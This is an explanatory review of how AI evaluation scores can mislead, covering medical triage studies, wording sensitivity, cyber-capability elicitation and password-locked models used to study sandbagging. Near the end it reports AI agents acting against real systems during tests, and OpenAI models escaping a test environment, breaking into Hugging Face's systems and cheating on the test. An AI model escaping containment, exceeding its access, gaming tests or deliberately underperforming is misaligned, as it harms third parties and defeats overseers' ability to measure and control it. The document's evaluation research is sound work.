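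The Mount Sinai answer key is well supported. Three physicians rated every case independently and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But all three co-wrote the study, and they worked from guidelines that one of them had collected. Their agreement shows that they interpreted those guidelines similarly. Doctors who had not seen the guidelines might have agreed less.

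A few disputed cases could change the conclusions. The gap between 78.7% and 84.4% is between three and four cases per model. With only four emergency cases, accepting C as well as D for one of them would change the emergency figures considerably. This would be a small change to the rules, since the key already accepts both answers for 24 of the 60 cases.

A better answer key would include the range of answers from a larger group of clinicians and allow conditional advice. Evaluators could then separate answers that almost every clinician considers unsafe from those on which clinicians disagree.

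### A change in advice or a change in scoring

The letter and free-text results could differ because the model gives different advice when it writes freely, or because it gives the same advice and something is lost when a judge converts it to a letter. The Macquarie design does not separate these explanations, because the model converts its own advice to a letter in one format and a judge does it in the other.

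One way to find out would be to let a model answer freely and then ask it, in the same conversation, which letter matches its advice. If it answers D where the judge assigned C, the scoring is at fault. Another way would be to remove the letters from the forced-choice replies, keep their explanations, and have clinicians rate those alongside the free-text answers without knowing which is which.

Neither version of the reply retested ChatGPT Health, so neither can show what caused its failures. The Mount Sinai team's records list its underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini, which is smaller than the models in the first version. OpenAI may also have added its own instructions or safeguards. GPT-5.2 succeeded on the original prompts, which makes it harder to blame them for ChatGPT Health's failures.

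The product has also changed since then. In June, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in free ChatGPT, performed about as well as the company's leading models on OpenAI's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). In July, it announced a dedicated space for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). The 51.6% figure comes from three days in January, but researchers were still citing it in August as evidence about a current product.

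Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on patients' questions about breathing problems. Among 50 responses to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. The questions differ from Mount Sinai's, so these numbers do not measure progress since January.

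### Looking inside smaller models

A related study asked where in a model the format effect arises. The model might read the case differently when it expects to choose a letter, or it might read the case in the same way and then turn it into a different answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, tested the 60 cases on three small models whose internal workings are open to inspection. Their results fill in all four cells of the two-by-two comparison:

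| Model | Clinical wording, letter | Clinical wording, free text | Patient wording, letter | Patient wording, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.3% | 63.3% | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 68.3% |

The smallest model did better with free text and the other two did worse, under both clinical and patient wording. With 60 cases, chance could explain all the differences under clinical wording and Qwen's difference under patient wording.

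The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to see what the models were representing. Features that respond to medical content were active while the models read the case in both formats, but inactive just before a model chose its answer letter. At that point, the most active features mainly reflected the multiple-choice instructions.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. While the model was processing the case, the classifier ranked an emergency above a non-emergency at least 95% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Just before the answer, this rate fell to 80–88% for the Gemma models and about 50% for Qwen.

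This favours the second explanation, that the difference arises when a model selects its answer. But part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because these models read from left to right and the case came before the instructions about the answer, so the format could not affect how they processed the case text. The researchers acknowledge that this guarantees some of the similarity. The classifier's accuracy also fell by about as much before free-text answers as before letter answers, so that drop cannot by itself explain why the two formats give different results.

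The smallest model got 14 cases right in free text but wrong when it had to choose a letter, and in all 14 it chose B when the answer was C. When the researchers tried every other assignment of the four letters to the four options, the model's average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. Most of this model's gap between the two formats therefore came from how the original test matched letters to options. Reassigning the letters made little difference to the other two models, so something else must account for most of their gap.

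These results don't prove what causes the effect. When the researchers altered the internal features associated with the format, at most 2 of the smallest model's 60 answers changed. The models are also far smaller than those used in commercial chatbots.

### The missing conversation

OpenAI's main objection was that people talk to ChatGPT Health over several turns, and neither team tested that. The Mount Sinai prompt forbids questions, and the Macquarie team's patient-style messages allow only one reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a newer test of medical chatbots, makes the same criticism of single-message tests, which cannot show whether a system changes its advice as the patient reveals more.

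A scripted conversation would test the objection directly. The evaluator would fix every fact about a patient in advance and disclose each one only when the model asked for it, so that the case was the same for every model. Clinicians would rate the final advice, including any conditions on it. The evaluator should run both this test and the single-message prompt on ChatGPT Health itself, on the same day, so that changes in the product can't explain a difference in the results.

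If ChatGPT Health asked about the asthma patient's breathing and then recommended the emergency room, that would mean the original prompt had hidden this ability. If it collected all the facts and still advised waiting a day or two, its judgement would be at fault. Failing to ask the right questions would also be a fault in the model, and a serious one in practice, because patients often do not know what to mention, as Riddle reports from an Oxford trial with members of the public.

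*ELICITED* (2026) comes close to this design. Language models play the clinician and question a simulated patient built from health records. At the first measurement, GPT-5.6 had drawn out 19% of the facts the patient could report, and by the last it had drawn out 66%. A single-message test misses most of that process. But a separate reader judges the urgency of the case from the collected facts, so *ELICITED* measures how well a model asks questions, not what it would tell the patient to do.

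## When high scores overstate reliability

Researchers and language models wrote the messages in the ChatGPT Health experiments. In an Oxford trial, members of the public wrote the messages, and they benefited much less from the models than the models' own scores would suggest.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home,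 which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group produced 600 responses.

Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their combined list. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, with no participant involved.

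| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | 56.3% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

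### Where the right answers were lost

The average score for identifying conditions fell by 26 points when participants described the symptoms themselves, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and their final answers. So more than half of the loss came after the model had a chance to mention the right condition.

The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list, which made it hard for participants to choose among them. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly higher than the models' rate.

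The scoring may exaggerate the gap. It did not penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list had more chances of a match. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone could have scored higher just by listing more.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Another seems to have held back details on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against them.

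The models also made mistakes. Twice, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In another conversation, a model gave a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number, though the participants were in the UK.

In one case, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but according to a note to their transcripts, only one had said the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The model may therefore have been responding to a real difference. Its advice to lie down was still dangerous, because these symptoms can mean meningitis even without a sudden onset, and it could have asked how the headache began.

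The results for level of care are harder to blame on participants. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the wrong level 44% of the time, and Llama 3 did not do significantly better on its own than the participants who used it.

### Who is responsible for an ordinary user's prompt

Whether a vague message excuses a bad answer depends on the claim someone is testing. If the claim is that a model can recognise gallstones from a full description, a failure is little evidence against it when the user left out where the pain is. If the claim is that people who consult a chatbot make better decisions, incomplete messages are part of normal use, and the failure counts against the product whether the user or the model caused it.

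Blaming the users also requires showing that an ordinary person could reasonably have done better. People without medical training often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask about them. The control group is also evidence against blaming the users. Random assignment should have spread careless and confused participants evenly across the groups, yet participants without a chatbot named more relevant conditions.

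Bean and colleagues blame the exchange of information in both directions between users and models, but most of their remedies are for developers. They want models that interview patients as doctors do, communicate their suggestions more clearly and respond more consistently. *CARE-Bench* similarly suggests that the best reply to a vague question about symptoms may be a few targeted questions and a brief safety warning. It also cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was that they were deciding whether to see a provider, which makes the claim about ordinary use important.

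Responsibility for a result can also lie with the product rather than the model inside it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots in the Google Health app, both built on the same model. One followed a structured process for preparing people for a medical appointment, and the other had minimal instructions. Across 866 conversations with 802 US adults, the structured version got better ratings from both participants and clinicians, who did not know which version they were rating. Because the model was the same, the improvement must have come from the product's design.

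That trial is a useful newer comparison, but it measured preparation for appointments and had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people now choose the right level of care more often with AI than without it. The clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings, so user satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking the advice.

Participants in the Oxford study used its three models between August and October 2024, and all three are far behind today's leading models. Newer models would probably do better when given the full scenarios, and they may also ask better questions. Bean and colleagues left open whether such improvements would lead to better results for real users, and the 2024 data are not enough to determine this.

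Testing new models on simulated patients is cheaper, but the Oxford team found that it poorly predicted how real people would do. When GPT-4o played the patient, it reached the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the real participants. Simulated patients also did well at naming conditions in different scenarios than people did. Exam questions were a poor guide too. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

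Researchers still use simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, a framework published in November 2026 for evaluating triage tools, has GPT-5.2 play the patient. A stronger model may imitate people better, but someone would have to compare it with real users to find out.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

A high score can also overstate reliability even when no user is confused. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on it in *Humanity's First Exam*. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that required consistency.

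The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

Google DeepMind actually sampled six answers to each question. The usual way to turn these into a four-attempt score is to ask how likely it is that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. If cᵢ is the number of correct answers to question i, the family's score is then

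∏ᵢ C(cᵢ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n, and the product runs over the four questions. If the exam uses this method, as seems likely, a single wrong answer among the 24 is expensive. The affected question scores C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the whole family gets a third of a point instead of one.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the consistency score. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its mistakes must therefore cluster on certain questions or families, which helps users, who can learn which kinds of task to check. Other models were much less consistent, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%.

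The top five models solved every family at least once in four attempts. This suggests they usually had the ability but failed to use it consistently. The consistency score alone, however, cannot show whether a model changed its answer to the same question or got one variant wrong every time.

About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A vague prompt is unlikely to explain why a model miscounted objects. The models had no tools, though, so a product that let a model enlarge part of an image might do better.

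These percentages don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures to look absurd, a criterion they called "Shock Value". A random sample of simple questions would probably produce higher scores.

People also make mistakes on these questions. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, according to Faisal. The fair comparison is with the best models' 96% to 98% rather than with 85.8%, because the raters did not have to be right 16 times.

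### Sensitivity to wording in newer models

The exam's variants can change the objects in a question as well as its wording. Other researchers have changed only the wording or formatting, which makes it easier to tell what caused a failure. In the best-known result, from 2024, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting changes that preserved meaning could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports a 30-point shift from changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt.

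Some later models are far steadier. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a test on 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance exam. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with no special prompt, 98.6% with an expert persona and 98.6% with a constrained format. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as stable. With scores this high, few answers could have switched between right and wrong. For GPT-5, at most 2.6% could have done so between no special prompt and the expert persona.

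When a model gets many questions wrong, its average accuracy can stay steady even if rewording changes many of its individual results. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings.

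An evaluation that rewords each question can measure accuracy in three ways: the average over all wordings, the share of questions a model gets right under at least one wording, and the share it gets right under every wording. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always misses 20, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 20 right under each wording. With five wordings, it averages 70%, but it gets about 79% right at least once and only about 61% right every time.

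Faghih and colleagues use the 79% as an estimate of the model's latent knowledge, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which wording produced the right one. A product can recover some of the difference by having the model reword the question and answer several versions, which improved performance in their experiments.

Some of the instability may come from the test itself. Human annotators agreed that the rewordings had exactly the same meaning in only 92–98% of the pairs they checked, so a few failures could be due to a changed question. All 13 models also scored 3 to 6 points lower on average on reworded school maths problems. If rewording affected scores at random, some models would have improved, so the models may have seen the original problems in training, or some rewordings may have been less clear. However, Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter checks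 on meaning, and their conclusions held.

Repeating a prompt may not reveal that a model is unreliable. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to choose the top 20 genes from a set of borderline candidates. Two similar prompts sometimes produced lists with very little overlap, even when each prompt produced nearly the same list every time. An evaluator who repeated only one of the prompts would have thought the model reliable.

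Rabanser and colleagues found that many models used as agents still react to superficial rewording, and that the latest ones are generally only modestly better. Real users also vary their requests more than most tests do. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that they add irrelevant details, change the order of their requirements and correct themselves halfway through a task.

### Reporting the best of several prompts

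Sensitivity to wording gives an evaluator an easy way to raise a score, which is to try several prompts and report the best result. Even if the prompts are equally good, one of them will do better by luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% with every prompt, and its scores vary independently. The best score an evaluator should expect is then roughly:

| Prompts tried | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
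|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 77% | 72% |
| 100 | 81% | 74% |

In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because a question that is hard under one prompt tends to be hard under the others. For the imaginary model with 20 unstable questions, only those 20 can change the score, and the best of ten prompts would average about 73%. Picking the best wording separately for each question inflates the score much more. It would give the same model close to 80%, and the evaluator would need the answer key.

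Retesting the best-scoring prompt on new questions removes the luck from its score, but the score may still overstate how well the model will work for customers who write their own prompts. A developer can build that prompt into the product, which makes the higher score fair, or report the average and worst scores across prompts alongside the best.

Outsiders can check for inflated scores by rerunning the tests. The research group Epoch AI did this for eight models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where a developer could gain a few points by sampling many answers and submitting the most common one. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch AI got 84.5%, while the figures for Grok 4 were 87.5% and 87%. Epoch AI found no evidence of this kind of inflation. Six of the eight reported scores were higher than its own, but none of the differences was statistically significant.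 The margins of error were wide enough that the comparison could easily have missed an advantage of a point or two.

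## Hacking tests that understated what models could do

On hacking tests, a score that is too low is a bigger worry than one that is too high, because companies and governments use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. In 2024, two teams used better elicitation to get far higher scores on hacking exercises where language models had done poorly.

### Project Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of security tests from Meta. In two of them, Buffer Overflow and Advanced Memory Corruption, the model reads a program with a memory flaw and has to supply an input that triggers it. The best scores, out of 1, were 0.05 on Buffer Overflow and 0.24 on Advanced Memory Corruption. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence "in their present states".

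Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the format made the tests unrealistically hard. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and it could not run the program. Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason in writing, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. Each model got up to 20 attempts, and software checked whether any of them had worked. The top scores rose to 1.00 and 0.76.

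The rise from 0.05 to 1.00 compares one attempt with many. But Glazunov and Brand also gave the models 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt, so it is possible to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of trying again. These are the scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo:

| Setup | Buffer Overflow, 1 attempt | Buffer Overflow, 20 attempts | Memory Corruption, 1 attempt | Memory Corruption, 20 attempts |
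|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On Buffer Overflow, most of the improvement came from the tools. On Memory Corruption, the tools raised the score only a little with a single attempt and much more with 20. The Memory Corruption scores come from a rerun in which Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution, which lowered Naptime's score from 0.76 to 0.55. Both rows use software that detects crashes more consistently than Meta's setup did. That change alone raised the one-attempt score with Meta's prompt from 0.12 to 0.26, so some of the original weakness was a measurement problem.

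The tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, whose 20-attempt score on Buffer Overflow rose from 0.19 to 0.21. The model's limits could explain so small a gain, but so could the prompt, which didn't mention that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve too, but reported no test of it. In METR's terms, much of Flash's failure was spurious, and an evaluator who had stopped after adding the tools would have blamed Flash for it.

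Glazunov and Brand did not conclude that these models were dangerous. The tests always contain a flaw to find, but much of real security research is working out where to look. Meta's scores greatly understated the models' capability, but its practical forecast for the models of early 2024 may still have been right.

### InterCode-CTF

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. InterCode-CTF is a collection of 100 such exercises from a practice site for high-school students. Its creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of them, and Google DeepMind later reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, December 2024) reported 81 of 85, or 95%. The paper came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky AI abilities.

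Palisade's changes were simple. The original agent saw only its last five steps, and it sometimes found the flag but ran out of its ten turns before submitting it. Palisade's agent saw its whole history, had common tools already installed, and formatted its commands and answers so the software could read them more easily. It also wrote down a thought before each action and made a plan partway through. It had 30 turns per attempt and five attempts per exercise.

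The jump from 29% to 95% also involved a change of model, from Gemini 1.0 to GPT-4o with plans by o1-preview. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o alone on the same 85 exercises. It solved 26 in one attempt and 43 in ten with the original agent, and 79 in five with Palisade's agent. The elicitation gap was therefore at least 36 exercises, even though the original agent had twice as many attempts.

Palisade's lead over the previous best agent, EnIGMA, is smaller than it appears. EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100 exercises. Palisade left out 15, mostly because they relied on web pages that no longer worked. If those 15 count as failures, Palisade's score is 81%.

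The exercises are public, so the models might have memorised some answers. Turtayev and colleagues grew suspicious when an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo submitted flags from other exercises. They then asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. They thought those seven might be easy. Even if Palisade's agent had solved all nine from memory, removing those exercises would leave it with 72 of 76 solved, still 95%.

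That check can't rule out subtler help from training, such as a model having memorised how to solve an exercise but not its flag. Turtayev and colleagues suspected that GPT models had been trained on part of the collection, which would make 95% a poor guide to performance on new exercises. Memorisation is a weaker explanation for the improvement from 43 to 79, because the same model was tested both times, although a better harness may have helped it use what it had memorised.

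### Scores that rise with the token budget

Both teams changed several things at once. In 2026 AISI focused on one of them, the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests it ran with Irregular, a security company, on private exercises. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction so the model could keep track of its earlier work. Models released in November 2025 kept improving as the budget grew, and older ones gained less. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

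A larger study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, followed in June. They tested ten models, from o3 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, on 71 capture-the-flag exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens. They also tested five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

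To find out whether a model was still improving at the limit, they calculated

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where B is the largest budget and y(B) is the average score within that budget. If a model solves 60% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 63% within 50 million, g is about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when g is below 1. All ten models were above that on the 71 exercises, as were three of the five on The Last Ones. The other two levelled off for what were probably opposite reasons: Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

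Larger token budgets do not help on every kind of test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

The budget also affects estimates of progress. At 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that the leading models have an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert about two hours. At 50 million, the estimate is 14 hours. As of May, the longest task in the collection took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

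AISI nevertheless kept the 2.5-million limit for the trend it published in May. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that a fixed limit makes results comparable over time, and that without one the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. It also says that the limit understates what models can do. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under the limit. Its failures on the sixth were due to the limit alone, since it always solved that task once AISI removed the limit.

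### Why a rising curve has no upper bound

In these studies, the score at a given budget counts every task the model solved with that many tokens or fewer, so a larger budget can never lower the score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is a lower bound on what the model could score with more tokens, and the only certain upper bound is 100%.

A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but it can also mislead. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks and stopped at 20 million would have seen a flat line at zero. Counting completed steps out of the 32 avoids this because it shows partial progress. A curve may also flatten because the harness loses track of earlier work, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did.

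Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in more than 20% of attempts on a set of hacking tasks. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling adds the same amount, the success rate with B million tokens is

s(B) = 5 + 17.9 × log₁₀(B/2) percent

which gives the following results:

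| Token budget | Success rate | Above the 20% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% | No |
| 5 million | 12.1% | No |
| 10 million | 17.5% | No |
| 20 million | 22.9% | Yes |
| 50 million | 30.0% | Yes |

The model scores well below the threshold at 2 million tokens, crosses it at about 14 million, and is above it at 20 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would report a score below the threshold, but should notice that the last doubling added 5.4 points and that another doubling would take the model above it.

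With 5 successes in 100 runs at the small budget, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 11%. More runs at that budget would not reveal the mistake and would make the evaluator more certain that the model was safe. At 20 million tokens, 23 successes in 100 runs give an interval of about 16% to 32%. The evaluator still can't be sure the model is over the threshold, but can't treat it as comfortably below either.

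The evaluator could also use the 20 million tokens for ten short attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), which is better than one long attempt. But retrying adds nothing if the same few easy tasks account for every success. The tasks that AISI's models solved only after 10 million tokens suggest that short attempts often can't replace long ones, so a careful evaluator would try both.

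### AISI's approach to elicitation experiments

AISI has a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. Researchers first establish a baseline to measure how much a new prompt or tool adds. They choose the type of analysis, run a small pilot, and keep information about the test tasks from leaking into the tuning. They also look for obvious failures they can fix, and report both the methods that worked and those that didn't.

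The details on separating tasks appear in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union. The guidance refers to AISI's protocol and divides the tasks into three groups:

- An exploratory set of about two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand.
- A tuning set with 70–80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings.
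- An evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, which evaluators do not look at until they have finished tuning.

These proportions are only a rule of thumb, and they are hard to apply to hacking tests. With 71 exercises, the evaluation set would hold at most 21, so if the model solved about half of them, the margin of error would be around 20 percentage points. The Last Ones is a single exercise and cannot be divided, so an evaluator who wants to tune a harness for it needs another simulated network to tune on.

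NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded, and why they chose the final one. It would help to record staff hours and spending too, because a claim that no prompt improved the score is much more convincing after two months of work than after an afternoon.

### What an attacker could afford

Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. If specialists spend months building a harness, switch off a model's safeguards and give it an enormous budget, the result may be a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal could do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that tests should measure how much a model adds to the tools and skills a particular attacker already has. It recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without the model.

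This objection is weak against large token budgets, because tokens are cheap. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open models.

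Irregular prefers to divide the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, because the price of a single run is misleading when runs rarely succeed. In the worked example, if tokens cost 20 cents per million and every run uses its full budget of 20 million, each success costs about $17. Almost any attacker could pay that, so the company should not dismiss the result as unrealistic.

The objection is stronger where money is not the main obstacle. In AISI's earlier simulated attacks, the attacker started with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. A novice might not gain that access, or might not know how to set up the agent. Evaluators can at least avoid assuming a single budget by publishing the whole curve. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low end is informative about attackers with few resources and the high end about those with many.

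Copying an attacker's tools in a test can also be dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access because an attacker would, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work in the autumn. The restrictions were necessary, but an agent may score lower if it has less access than an attacker would give it.

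Keeping exercises private protects against memorised answers but not against theft. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the episode as a sign of dangerous ability as well as misbehaviour. The cheating makes the test score worthless, but the break-in is evidence of hacking ability that no test had to elicit.

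### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's latest results, published on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, come from its hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Every run that the two Astra models completed ended in success, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the network. AISI says it tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but the results don't show what someone could do with the public versions.

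Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. An attacker could easily afford that, but might not get the same result, because no security team was watching the test network and a setup error gave the model a head start. Until AISI repeats the test without the error, it will be unclear how much the head start helped.

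Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, again without planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed. It still failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the Elite ones, the hardest group. The vulnerabilities it found are firm evidence of its abilities, but its failures are weaker evidence of its limits unless its success rate had stopped rising as the budget grew.

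## Testing elicitation on models with hidden abilities

Irregular could not tell how many of GPT-6 Astra's failures better elicitation would have fixed, because nobody knows a new model's true ability. To get around this, researchers train a model to do well only when the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. The score with the password shows researchers the model's ability in advance, so the experiment tests the elicitation method rather than the model.

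If the locked model scores L, the password raises its score to P, and elicitation without the password raises it to E, then the share of the hidden ability recovered is

R = (E − L) / (P − L)

If a model scores 25% without its password and 75% with it, a method that raises the score to 65% without the password recovers 80% of the gap. With an ordinary model, the evaluator sees the score the method reaches but has no password score to compare it with.

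The main worry behind these experiments is sandbagging. A model might deliberately underperform on a dangerous-capability evaluation to avoid extra safeguards, or a developer might train it to do so, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from regulators.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Their models imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which gives no help with any particular problem. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs in code, answering multiple-choice questions and, as a toy exercise, applying simple functions in sequence.

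Fine-tuning needed few demonstrations (examples of good answers). On tasks with long answers, one was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. A worked solution shows the model a lot about what a competent answer looks like, whereas one letter out of four carries at most two bits of information and is easy to memorise.

Fine-tuning never raised the models' scores on code explanations to the level they reached with the password. The demonstrations were reference explanations, which were worse than the best ones the models had learned to write through reinforcement learning. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used samples from their strongest model as demonstrations, the gap almost disappeared.

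Poor demonstrations had a similar effect. Models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, scored higher than Llama but often far below what they scored with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

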